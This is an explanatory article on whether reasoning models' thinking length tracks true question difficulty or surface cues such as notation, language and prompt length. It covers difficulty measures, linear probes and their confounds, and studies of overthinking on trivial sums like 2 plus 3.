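# What sets how long reasoning models think: surface cues or true difficulty

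## Thinking length, difficulty and how a probe reads them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The working consists of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model's thinking length on a question is the number of tokens in its working. Longer thinking makes users wait longer and costs more.

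Reasoning models think longer, on average, on harder questions. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this observation. Yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote 619 tokens when asked for 1 plus 2, an example that the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces. Either the model writes at least a few hundred tokens for even the easiest question, or something besides difficulty helps set the length. One candidate is the features that usually accompany difficulty, such as mathematical notation or a long prompt. Testing that idea requires a definition of difficulty, because the word can refer to several quantities.

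### How the working comes to an end

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. A reasoning model writes out its working until it draws a special end-of-thinking token, then writes its answer. The length of the working therefore doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

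A small change in the logit of the end-of-thinking token can therefore change the thinking length a great deal. Suppose the token has the same small probability p at every step, so that the mean thinking length is 1/p. Lowering the logit by about 0.7 halves p, for example from 1 in 300 to 1 in 600, which doubles the mean length from 300 tokens to 600. In real models p varies from step to step, but changing the logit still changes the length. When Sheng and colleagues shifted the internal state of reasoning models in one direction, the logit fell and the thinking grew longer, and shifting it the opposite way did the reverse.

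The internal state here means activations, the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At every token position it carries along a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds something to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a rescaling, as

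h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, the attention term Attn brings in information from other positions, h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its contribution, and MLP is a small network that transforms the list at a single position. Because attention carries information forward through the text, the list at the end of a prompt can hold a good deal about the whole question.

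Pre-generation activations are the model's internal state after it has read the question and before it writes its first token. Researchers often take them from the fixed text that a chat format appends to every prompt. Because this text is the same for every question, any difference in its activations between two questions must come from earlier in the prompt.

### Four kinds of difficulty

Consider one question: what is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 200, leaving out the multiples of 7? (It is 17,258.)

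Required work measures difficulty by the number of steps a stated procedure needs, so a claim about it means little unless it names the procedure. For example, adding the 172 numbers from 1 to 200 that are not multiples of 7 one at a time takes 171 additions. Someone who knows the formula for the sum of a run of whole numbers can find the full total, find the total of the multiples of 7, and subtract, all in seven operations. Raising the limit from 200 to 400 doubles the additions to 342, but the formula method still takes seven operations.

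Human difficulty is how hard people find the question, and it has to come from test results. Item response theory, a standard statistical method in educational testing, takes the table of who answered what correctly and estimates from it an ability for each person and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

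P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%. Such estimates require many test-takers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used medical licensing questions that had each been given to more than 300 medical students. The estimates also depend on the population tested. The sum above would probably be hard for fourteen-year-olds and easy for mathematics undergraduates.

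Model difficulty is how often a given model, under given settings, fails the question. The experimenter draws K answers and computes

model difficulty = 1 − (number of correct answers) / K

If a model gets the sum right in 48 attempts out of 50, the sum's model difficulty is 0.04, however hard fourteen-year-olds find it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from their smaller models but only 5 from a larger, more expensive one. With five answers, the estimate moves in steps of 0.2, and its standard error for a question the model solves half the time is about 0.22, compared with 0.07 for fifty answers. The measured difficulty also depends on what counts as a pass. If one success in five is enough, a question that a model fails on half its single attempts looks nearly solved, because five independent attempts all fail only about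 3% of the time.

People and models may not even rank questions in the same order of difficulty. Li and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to more than twenty language models, treating them as examinees, and found that questions hard for people were often trivial for the models.

The remaining notion is the shortest working that suffices for a correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measure it by cutting a finished stretch of working into steps, t = (u₁, …, u_N), at its line breaks. After each prefix they append a fixed phrase that forces the model to answer at once. The difficulty of the question for that model is the size of the smallest prefix after which the forced answer is right:

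smallest i in {0, 1, …, N} such that answer(u₁, …, u_i) is correct

A value of zero means that the model can answer correctly with no working. On the sum, a model might write 900 tokens although the correct answer was available after 60. The measure is undefined if no prefix gives the right answer, and a forced answer can be right by luck, especially in a multiple-choice test. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) uses a cruder measure that doesn't require cutting the working short. It takes the length of the shortest complete working among all the correct answers that models have generated for a question.

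Caldarella and colleagues measure the smallest sufficient prefix mainly because average thinking length is a bad substitute for it. On questions about diagrams and other images, that prefix was often empty, but the models kept writing well beyond it. Defining hard questions as those with long working also makes it impossible to test whether length follows difficulty. Whether 900 tokens is a lot for the sum depends on what it is compared with: seven operations, a failure rate of 0.04, 60 sufficient tokens, or the results of a class of fourteen-year-olds.

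### Surface cues, and two places where things can go wrong

A surface cue is a feature of how a question is written that can change while the work needed to answer it stays the same. For example, "Add the whole numbers from 1 to 4" and "evaluate Σk for k = 1 to 4" differ in notation but require the same additions. Prompt length, the required answer format and the story around the numbers are also surface cues.

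In most collections of questions, surface cues are correlated with difficulty. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, examined mathematics problems that experts had written to defeat language models, and found that longer prompts were associated with more failures across the five models they tested. The association was modest, and they do not interpret it as causal. A longer question may also contain more conditions to satisfy, which adds work, so prompt length is a surface cue only when the extra words don't change what the solver has to do.

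A question seems to affect thinking length in two steps. First, the model's activations may contain a difficulty estimate, meaning information that can be used to predict how hard the question is or how long the working will be. Second, that estimate may influence when the model produces the end-of-thinking token. Either step can fail while the other works. If the estimate rises with the amount of notation instead of the work required, and thinking length follows the estimate, the working will be too long on an easy question written in symbols. Alternatively, the estimate might be accurate but thinking length might not follow it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this second kind in the middle of the working, where activations carry a signal that an answer is already correct but the model makes little use of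 it to stop.

Both failures produce too many tokens on an easy question, so telling them apart requires some way to measure the model's estimate of difficulty.

### The linear probe

The usual instrument is the linear probe, a linear function that a researcher fits to a model's activations in order to predict a label. The researcher runs the model on many questions, stores the activation vector h for each one, and attaches the label y, which may be a human difficulty score, a success rate or a thinking length. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

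ŷ = w·h + b

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b so as to make a loss small. For numerical labels Lugoloobi and colleagues use squared error with a penalty on large weights, which is known as ridge regression:

loss = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum runs over the training questions and the second over the weights, and α sets how heavily the penalty counts. One set of competition problems provided only 640 training questions, fewer than the numbers in a single activation vector, so without the penalty a probe could match every training label exactly and still predict new ones badly. Sheng and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the weights instead of the square (Lasso regression), which drives many weights to exactly zero. For yes-or-no labels, such as whether the model solved the question, a logistic function turns the weighted sum into a probability,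 and the loss becomes cross-entropy, which is largest for confident mistakes. The language model stays frozen throughout, and the probe is scored on questions held out of training.

One of the two scores that recur in this literature is Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same questions. It is 1 when the probe puts the questions in the right order, −1 when it reverses the order, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. If the true order of five questions is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the probe swaps the first two and the last two, the correlation is 0.8. Only order counts, so a probe isn't penalized for scoring every question too low by the same amount. Li and colleagues choose this measure partly because it works for both continuous scores and labels like "easy" and "hard".

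AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is used for yes-or-no labels. For a probe that predicts success, it is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model solved gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question it failed, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

### What a good score leaves open

If a probe ranks new questions by human difficulty with a Spearman correlation of 0.8, that result alone doesn't show that the activations represent difficulty, or that the model uses such a representation to set its thinking length.

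The claim about representation is open to confounding. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can do well by detecting some other feature that correlates with the label. If hard questions in the collection tend to contain more notation, a probe that detects only notation will still rank the questions fairly well by difficulty. Testing on new questions from the same collection does not rule this out, because the correlation is there too.

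The best-known safeguard, the control task, also cannot rule out a probe that relies on surface cues. In a control task, the experimenter gives the inputs random labels and checks that the probe can no longer predict them, which guards against a probe so flexible that it merely memorises. A probe that relies on notation would still pass, because random labels are as unrelated to notation as they are to difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark, therefore recommends a second control, the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items. For difficulty probes, the equivalent is a text baseline, which predicts difficulty from only the wording or word count of the question.

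Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, works through a closely related case with some algebra. The probes in question read the first few tokens of a model's working and predict whether that attempt will succeed. AUROC compares pairs made up of one success and one failure. Some pairs come from the same problem and the rest from different problems, so the score splits:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

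with λ the share of pairs that come from the same problem. In a study with one attempt per problem λ is zero, and a high score may reflect nothing except which problems are easy. The effect is large in practice. Bulut rebuilt a published probe as closely as possible and obtained 0.849 from the first four tokens when pooling all problems. Among attempts at the same problem the score was 0.496, which is chance. A measure of problem difficulty that never saw the working reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1.

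To learn whether a probe picks up difficulty or notation, one has to vary difficulty while holding notation fixed, and then do the reverse. Where no such set of questions exists, statistical adjustment is a partial substitute, because it can remove only the effects of cues that researchers have measured. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the length of an item correlated at 0.669 with the time people took over it, so a raw comparison of human time with model tokens would largely have reflected item length. The study therefore used partial correlation, which removes from both quantities whatever prompt length can predict and correlates the remainders. Such adjustments can change the conclusion as well as the size of an effect. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that on competitive programming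 problems, the raw correlation between difficulty and the directness of a model's internal path was negative for all models, and that reasoning models differed from their ordinary counterparts only after adjustment for output length.

The claim about use fails because the researcher fits the probe after the model has finished training, and the probe plays no part in the model's computation. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe may show that activations correlate with a property without showing whether the model uses that property in its predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this with synthetic data in which one property was pure noise with respect to the task. Probes still recovered that property from the trained network well above chance.

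Showing use takes an intervention. One can delete the probe's direction from the activations,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether behaviour changes, or one can add a multiple of some direction and watch the effect, which researchers call steering. Deletion is the weaker test when nothing happens, because, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Steering can move several features at once.

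The steering experiment of Sheng and colleagues is an intervention of this kind. It supports the link from estimate to length, but it is much weaker evidence for the link from question to estimate. They computed their direction by subtracting the average activations on the easiest questions of a mathematics benchmark from the average on harder ones. The difference therefore includes anything else that separates those groups, such as notation, so the direction could control thinking length while partly reflecting how the questions look.

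### Separating a cue from difficulty

An invented example shows what a clean separation looks like. Take a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones, and write every question twice, once in plain words and once in heavy notation, so that required work stays the same across the two versions. Suppose a reasoning model has these mean thinking lengths, in tokens:

| | Plain words | Heavy notation |
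|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 900 |
| Hard | 1,500 | 2,100 |

Reading across a row changes the cue and leaves difficulty alone. The change is 900 − 300 = 600 tokens for easy questions and 2,100 − 1,500 = 600 for hard ones. Reading down a column changes difficulty and leaves the cue alone: 1,500 − 300 = 1,200 tokens in plain words, and 2,100 − 900 = 1,200 in notation. This imaginary model responds to both, and twice as strongly to difficulty. The four means fit the formula

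length = 300 + 1,200 · D + 600 · N

where D is 1 for hard questions and N is 1 for questions in notation. Real data would rarely be so tidy. Notation might add 600 tokens to easy questions and nothing to hard ones, in which case no single number would describe its effect.

The model may need the 600 tokens to translate the symbols before it can start, and the lengths alone cannot rule this out. Reading the working would help, as would comparing the shortest sufficient working in the two versions. If the notation version needs only 20 more tokens, translation does not explain 600. The lengths also don't show which link is responsible. Finding that out requires the difficulty estimate in all four cells. If the estimate rises with notation, the problem starts between the question and the estimate. If the estimate is the same for both versions but the lengths still differ, the extra tokens come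 from a later step.

Now suppose the researcher has only an ordinary collection, in which the easy questions are all in plain words and the hard ones all in notation. Two cells of the table are then empty, and the other two are 300 tokens for the easy questions and 2,100 for the hard ones. The data fit equally well whether the 1,800-token difference comes entirely from difficulty, which is the natural explanation, entirely from notation, or from any combination of the two.

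A probe for thinking length is in the same position. Imagine that the activations contain D and N as two separate features of equal scale. Three different probes then make perfect predictions on the collection and part company on the questions it lacks:

| Question | Actual mean | Probe using difficulty only | Probe using notation only | Probe using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, plain | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
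| Hard, notation | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Easy, notation | 900 | 300 | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| Hard, plain | 1,500 | 2,100 | 300 | 1,200 |

Ridge regression would favour the probe with equal weights, because two weights of 900 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1,800. The data cannot distinguish between the probes, so this choice would depend only on the penalty, and it would be wrong because the true weights are 1,200 and 600.

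Partial overlap between notation and difficulty also distorts the estimate of difficulty's effect, in proportion to the overlap. If 10% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones carry notation, the easy questions average 360 tokens and the hard ones 2,040. A researcher who ignores notation would attribute the whole 1,680-token gap to difficulty, although notation accounts for 480 of those tokens. Comparing questions that match on notation or difficulty would still recover the right figures. But in a collection of 200 questions, half of them hard, only 10 easy questions would have notation and only 10 hard ones would lack it. Separating the 600 tokens that notation adds from the 1,200 that difficulty adds would depend on those 20 questions.

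## Long reasoning on trivial arithmetic

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found that reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary language models to answer "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The question takes one addition, so a reasoning model whose thinking length followed difficulty would answer it almost at once. So would a model whose thinking length followed the length of the prompt or the amount of notation, because the question is short and has almost no notation.

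### Thirteen solutions to one sum

When asked to add 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in November 2024, wrote 901 tokens and solved the problem 13 times. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. Later ones split the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, solved a small equation, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic, where 2 plus 3 need not be 5. DeepSeek-R1 used 936 tokens on the same question.

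*Efficient Reasoning Models* prints in full R1's 619-token answer to "1 plus 2", which follows the same pattern. The working reaches 3 in its second paragraph with an example about apples. It then gets 3 again using fingers, a number line, books, remembered addition facts, the union of two sets and an equation.

The length of a single response is a noisy measurement, because a second run may be much longer or shorter. Chen and colleagues drew ten responses per question from QwQ on a set of mathematics problems. The shortest correct response to each question averaged 1,051 tokens, and the longest averaged 2,259. They therefore also measured response length across three whole test sets: ASDIV, with 2,305 elementary-school word problems; GSM8K, with 1,319 multi-step grade-school problems; and MATH500, with 500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5.

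Another language model split each response into solutions, which are stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer. Depending on the test set, 76% to 80% of QwQ's responses and 59% to 63% of R1's had two to four solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that reached the correct answer, the first solution was already correct. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response.

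Chen and colleagues turned these observations into two measures. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response that the model had written by the time it first gave the correct answer, averaged over N questions:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ · T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, T̂ᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer, and σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. QwQ's response to 2 plus 3 scores 39/901, or 4.3%. Its average was 41.9% on ASDIV and 52.3% on MATH500. The measure depends on accuracy as well as brevity, since a response with no correct solution scores zero, and an ordinary model that writes a single solution gets a score equal to its accuracy.

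Process efficiency ignores correctness and asks how much of the response tries something new:

process efficiency = (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ / Tᵢ

Dᵢ counts the tokens in solutions whose strategy has not yet appeared in the response. GPT-4o sorted QwQ's 13 solutions into seven strategies. The first solutions using each strategy total 323 of 901 tokens, or 35.8%. The measure is generous, because it counts writing 2 and 3 in another number system as efficient.

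### More rounds, fewer tokens

Chen and colleagues also concluded that models produce more rounds of solution on easier problems. The models do not use more tokens on those problems, however. The table gives the paper's averages and the tokens per round calculated from them.

| | ASDIV | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ: rounds | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| QwQ: tokens | 742 | 773 | 2,408 |
| QwQ: tokens per round | 212 | 249 | 752 |
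| R1: rounds | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| R1: tokens | 845 | 1,056 | 2,704 |
| R1: tokens per round | 188 | 246 | 629 |

The number of rounds hardly changed across the test sets, and QwQ's was lower on GSM8K than on the harder MATH500. The trend was clearer within MATH500, where rounds fell as problems got harder. QwQ averaged 3.7 rounds at levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 at levels 4 and 5, while R1 went from 4.6 to 3.9. Total tokens rose with every level. The counting rule may explain part of the fall in rounds, because it excludes attempts that the model abandons before reaching an answer, and hard problems probably produce more of those.

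These models do think longer on harder questions, mostly because each round of reasoning gets longer. They go through about as many rounds on easy questions as on hard ones, which is why their reasoning on easy questions looks odd.

### The same sums after reasoning training

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding a list, sorting it, finding its median or dividing one number by another. A program generates fresh problems from whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

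Their most useful comparison is between Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made from it by further training on long worked solutions. Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens per problem and got 78.9% right. Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066 tokens and got 72.2% right. On one sum of eight numbers, Phi-4 added them one at a time in 272 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning took 4,837 tokens to reach the same total, because it checked each addition, repeated the whole chain, and then regrouped the numbers for a third pass. (The paper attaches the count of 272 to two different lists of numbers, so the averages are better evidence than the example.)

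Reasoning training can increase accuracy as well as length. The reasoning version of Phi-4-mini used 3,172 tokens, compared with 292 for the original, and its accuracy was 70.2%, up from 54.8%.

Srivastava and colleagues also read about 5,000 responses and tagged each long one with its main pattern. Redundant verification was the main pattern in 41% of Phi-4-reasoning's long responses and 6% of Phi-4's. Telling Phi-4-reasoning to answer in minimal tokens without explanation cut its average response to 2,235 tokens and lowered its accuracy by four points. That length was still about six times Phi-4's average under the ordinary prompt.

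### How much of the working the answer needed

Chen and colleagues could count a solution only where the text stated an answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, instead made the model answer after every step of its reasoning, the method Caldarella and colleagues use to find the shortest sufficient reasoning. Each step was at least a dozen words long, and the count started at one step, not zero. The study used only responses whose final answer was right. The surplus in the table is the average number of steps written beyond those needed.

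| | GSM8K: written | needed | surplus | MATH-500: written | needed | surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 9.3 | 21.3 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 23.0 | 1.2 | 21.8 | 46.1 | 7.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 16.4 | 1.1 | 15.3 | 61.6 | 9.1 | 52.5 |

On grade-school problems, each model needed only its first step to reach the answer in at least half of its correct responses, but that step did not necessarily contain the solution. When GPT-4o-mini had to answer from Qwen3's truncated working on GSM8K, the share of Qwen3's steps that could be removed fell from 90.6% to 33.5%. Qwen3 evidently did much of the arithmetic internally, without writing it down.

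The steps needed rise steeply with difficulty. For QwQ, they went from 1.1 at level 1 of MATH-500 to 16.0 at level 5, and the removable share fell from 94.7% to 84.7%. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varied the token budget directly and similarly found that the best budget rose from about 1,000 tokens at level 1 to about 7,500 at level 5.

Caldarella and colleagues mainly study what happens after the sufficient point. They call the continuation verbose if the final answer is still correct and harmful if it has become wrong. On problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 lines and got 58.3% correct. Stopping each response at its first correct point would have reduced the average to 29.9 lines and raised accuracy to 91.7%. The 33-point difference is the share of problems on which the model reached a correct answer but ended on a wrong one.

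No user could gain those 33 points, because finding the stopping point requires the answer key. The procedure also counts lucky guesses as correct, and a response with hundreds of prefixes has hundreds of chances to include one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice tests, whereas harmful continuation was more than twice as common in free-form answers. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the bias remains. They also tested a rule that needs no answer key, on questions with images. Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five lines halved the length but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

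Other measurements also show a large surplus. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after settling on the final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds that, across six models, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the point of best measured accuracy. These studies use standard benchmarks, not trivial sums, and many of the models they test date from 2025, so the results don't show how long a model released in 2026 would think about 2 plus 3.

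### Does the model overrate the question?

At least three things could explain why the model spent 901 tokens on 2 plus 3. Its difficulty estimate may be too high. It may have learned a minimum length that applies regardless of the estimate. Or the estimate may be right, but training may have left the model with a habit of checking.

The visible text mostly suggests that overrating is not the cause. If it were, signs of the inflated estimate should appear somewhere, and the working on a trivial question should resemble the working on a harder one. But R1 begins its response to 2 plus 3 by remarking that "it seems pretty straightforward, but I want to make sure I understand it fully". In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often commented that a question was simple before they started on it, then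 wrote redundant working anyway. Their 422 very easy questions, in English and Chinese, covered general knowledge and simple instructions as well as reasoning. They included a question only if four small ordinary models each answered it correctly in all 30 attempts.

A remark like "this is simple" is weak evidence about the model's internal estimate of difficulty, since the model can produce it even if it is unconnected to what sets the length of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues could also predict difficulty from the models' activations, but that doesn't show whether the estimate is too high for a particular question. The remarks do rule out a simple version of the explanation, in which the model treats 2 plus 3 as a hard problem throughout its reasoning.

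### A learned minimum length

If models have a minimum response length, their responses to easy questions should cluster near some value, with little difference in length between easy and very easy questions. The length beyond what a question needs should also shrink as questions get harder, because the necessary working takes up more of the minimum.

The evidence fits the first prediction fairly well. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, wrote 32% more tokens on GSM8K than on ASDIV, while QwQ wrote only 4% more. On Zhang and colleagues' easy questions, length depended on a model's family and hardly at all on its size. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters averaged 583 to 702 tokens. Six smaller models trained on R1's outputs averaged 430 to 490, although the smallest got 81.5% of the questions right and the largest 99.4%. The questions were plainly harder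 for the smallest model, but it wrote about as much as the others. The four small ordinary models, by comparison, averaged 42 tokens.

Phi-4-reasoning shows the clearest sign of a minimum response length. When Srivastava and colleagues cut its responses off at 1,024 tokens, the responses averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so almost all of them must have reached the limit. At most about one in 70 could have been as short as the 312 tokens that the paper shows for sorting a short list. The Qwen3 models averaged only 753 to 791 tokens under the same limit, so many of their responses must have ended earlier. If there is a minimum, it differs a great deal from model to model.

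Even a single model may not have one typical reasoning length for trivial questions. Nemotron-49B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, averaged 540 tokens on the English questions of Zhang and colleagues and 169 on the Chinese ones, although both sets were trivial for the small models. Language, a surface cue, seems to affect reasoning length here, as notation and answer format do in other experiments.

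The prediction about the surplus fails, because Zhai and colleagues found that the surplus grew on the harder test set for all three models in the table. Qwen3's rose from 15.3 steps to 52.5. A minimum length may explain why these models write so much about trivial sums, but not why they write so much after reaching the answer to a competition problem.

### A habit of checking

If training has taught the model to check its work, the correct answer should come early and most of the remaining text should be verification. This extra text should also grow with difficulty, since checking a long solution takes longer than checking a short one. The data match these predictions. The nearly constant number of rounds in Chen and colleagues' results fits especially well, because three or four rounds take about 700 tokens on an elementary-school problem and 2,400 on a competition problem.

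Zhai and colleagues offer a reason why training would produce the habit. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models commonly rewards a correct final answer and ignores length. In their simplified model, a problem needs K successful steps, each attempted step succeeds with probability p, and training maximises

J = P(at least K successes) − λ · E[T]

where T is the number of steps before the model stops and λ is the price of a step. Setting λ to zero gives a reward that ignores length. They claim to prove that no policy with a finite expected length is then optimal.

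The claim is too strong as stated. A policy that keeps attempting steps until it has K successes always earns the reward, and it needs only K/p attempts on average. This policy is a valid counterexample because the proof also relies on a policy that can observe its number of successes.

If the reward doesn't penalize length, a model that can tell when it has finished neither gains nor loses by continuing, so it never learns to stop. But if it can't tell, continuing helps a little. If one attempt at a sum succeeds with probability 0.9, two independent attempts give a 0.99 chance of at least one success, and three give 0.999. The reward therefore favors making the third attempt, even though it adds only 0.009.

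Changing the training can reduce this habit. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to prefer its own shorter responses, trimmed to the first correct solution and one more, over its longest ones. On ASDIV, the average response fell from 3.5 rounds to 2.0 and from 742 tokens to 382, while accuracy went from 96.9% to 96.8%. On MATH500, token use fell by 45% and accuracy by 0.2 points. *CODA* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter models on an easy word problem about bottle caps. The one trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method tended to restate such problems and dwell on irrelevant details, while the one trained to match its effort to difficulty went straight to the subtraction.

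These results favour a habit of checking over a minimum number of tokens, at least for QwQ and R1. They don't rule out a minimum number of rounds, but that would be much the same as a habit of checking. A direct test would use equally easy questions whose solutions take different amounts of writing, such as adding two single digits and adding twenty of them. The responses should be similar in length if the models have a token minimum, but several times longer for the longer sum if they have a habit of checking.

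A model might recheck 2 plus 3 because it overestimates the chance of an error, or because it checks everything by habit. The text would look the same in both cases, and token counts can't distinguish them. A better test would be to lower the model's estimate on an easy question, for example by steering, and see whether the checking stops.

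## Notation, answer format and framing

"What is 1 to the power 2^235423523?" takes one step to answer, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The exponent would have almost 71 million digits if written out, but the solver doesn't need to calculate it. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the question as one of its examples for a method that pauses a reasoning model and gives it outside feedback.

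Reasoning models write at length even about 1 plus 2, so a long response to this question would not by itself show that the notation caused the length. A better test would also ask the same model "What is 1 to the power 3?" and repeat both questions many times. The rule about powers of 1 answers both in one step, so a difference in mean length would have to come from the exponent. Someone would still need to read the working, because a model might multiply out 1 × 1 × 1 for the small exponent and use the rule only for the large one.

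Another puzzle in the paper shows how ordinary wording can make a model reason for longer. Between 30 and 50 students come to an archery class each week, and they usually split into equal groups. This week Betty, one of the two teachers, cannot split them into equal groups, even if both teachers join in. The number of students and that number plus two must therefore both be prime, so there are 41 students.

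Wang and colleagues show the working of their base model, a reasoning model without the feedback method. The model worked out early that a prime number of students would fit, but interpreted "usually" to mean that this week's number had to be composite. It found three composite numbers, 35, 39 and 45, that become prime when 2 is added, and searched over several pages for a reason to choose one. After considering prime powers, square-free numbers and Carmichael numbers, it answered 35.

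Deleting the remark about what usually happens would not change the solution, but the model repeatedly returns to it in its working. Wang and colleagues did not run the puzzle without the remark, so the evidence is one response and the reasons stated in it. If the remark was responsible, it was because it created an apparent contradiction that the model kept trying to resolve, not because it made the puzzle look advanced.

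### How OptimalThinkingBench chose its easy questions

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models, with and without reasoning, partly on questions that should need almost no thinking. They had Llama-4-Maverick, an ordinary language model from Meta, write up to five questions for each combination of 72 subjects and four answer types: a number, a choice from a list, a word or short phrase, or a paragraph. They asked it for questions that a model could answer with at most 10 to 20 tokens of thinking.

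Llama then answered each question eight times, and Aggarwal and colleagues kept only the questions for which all eight answers matched the one written with the question. This left 1,327 general questions, to which they added 133 competition problems from the two easiest levels of MATH. A typical easy question is how long a 1-metre steel rod is in centimetres.

The filter was fairly lenient. At most 1,440 general questions went in, so at least 92% passed. A question that Llama answers correctly 90% of the time would have a 43% chance of passing all eight attempts. Because Llama also wrote the questions and graded the answers, its consistent results do not guarantee that the questions are clear. One question was about the name of the atmospheric layer that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The expected answer is the ozone layer, but one reasoning model used much of its working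 to decide what the question meant, going back and forth between the ozone layer and the stratosphere, which contains it, before choosing the stratosphere.

Even so, nearly all the questions are easy, and every reasoning model wrote far more than 20 tokens about them. The averages ranged from 154 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 3,303 for Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral. The Qwen3 models averaged between 1,373 and 1,632. Thinking improved accuracy slightly. Qwen3-8B got 98.1% of the questions right with it and 95.9% without it.

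In the benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues varied two surface cues, the number of answer options and the instructions added to the prompt, while keeping the questions the same. To study two others, subject and answer type, they compared different questions, so those results are correlations.

### Simple mathematics and questions with numeric answers

GPT-OSS-20B thought about ten times as long on the simple mathematics as on the general questions. The benchmark's overall averages seem to weight the two sets equally, since weighting by number of questions would put Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the mathematics above 100%. If so, GPT-OSS-20B's overall average of 467 tokens works out to roughly 85 tokens per general question and 850 per mathematics problem.

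GPT-OSS-20B's tenfold ratio is in large part due to its short responses to general questions. Qwen3-8B averaged 854 tokens on those questions and, by the same calculation, about 2,320 on the mathematics. Its ratio is only 2.7, but its gap of nearly 1,500 tokens is about twice GPT-OSS-20B's.

How difficult the questions are for the models does not explain the gap, because the models compared were more accurate on the mathematics than on the general questions. The amount of work required might explain some of it. Even an easy competition problem can take several calculations, while a general question often requires recalling only one fact. A model that habitually checks its work also has those calculations to check.

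Results from a retrained model suggest that the work itself does not require the gap. AdaptThink is a training method whose reward depends on length as well as correctness. Aggarwal and colleagues tested it on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs. The table gives the published averages for general questions and the mathematics averages implied by the overall figures.

| | General: tokens | General: accuracy | Mathematics: tokens | Mathematics: accuracy |
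|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 562 | 85.1% | about 1,780 | about 98% |
| With AdaptThink | 356 | 85.4% | about 66 | about 96% |

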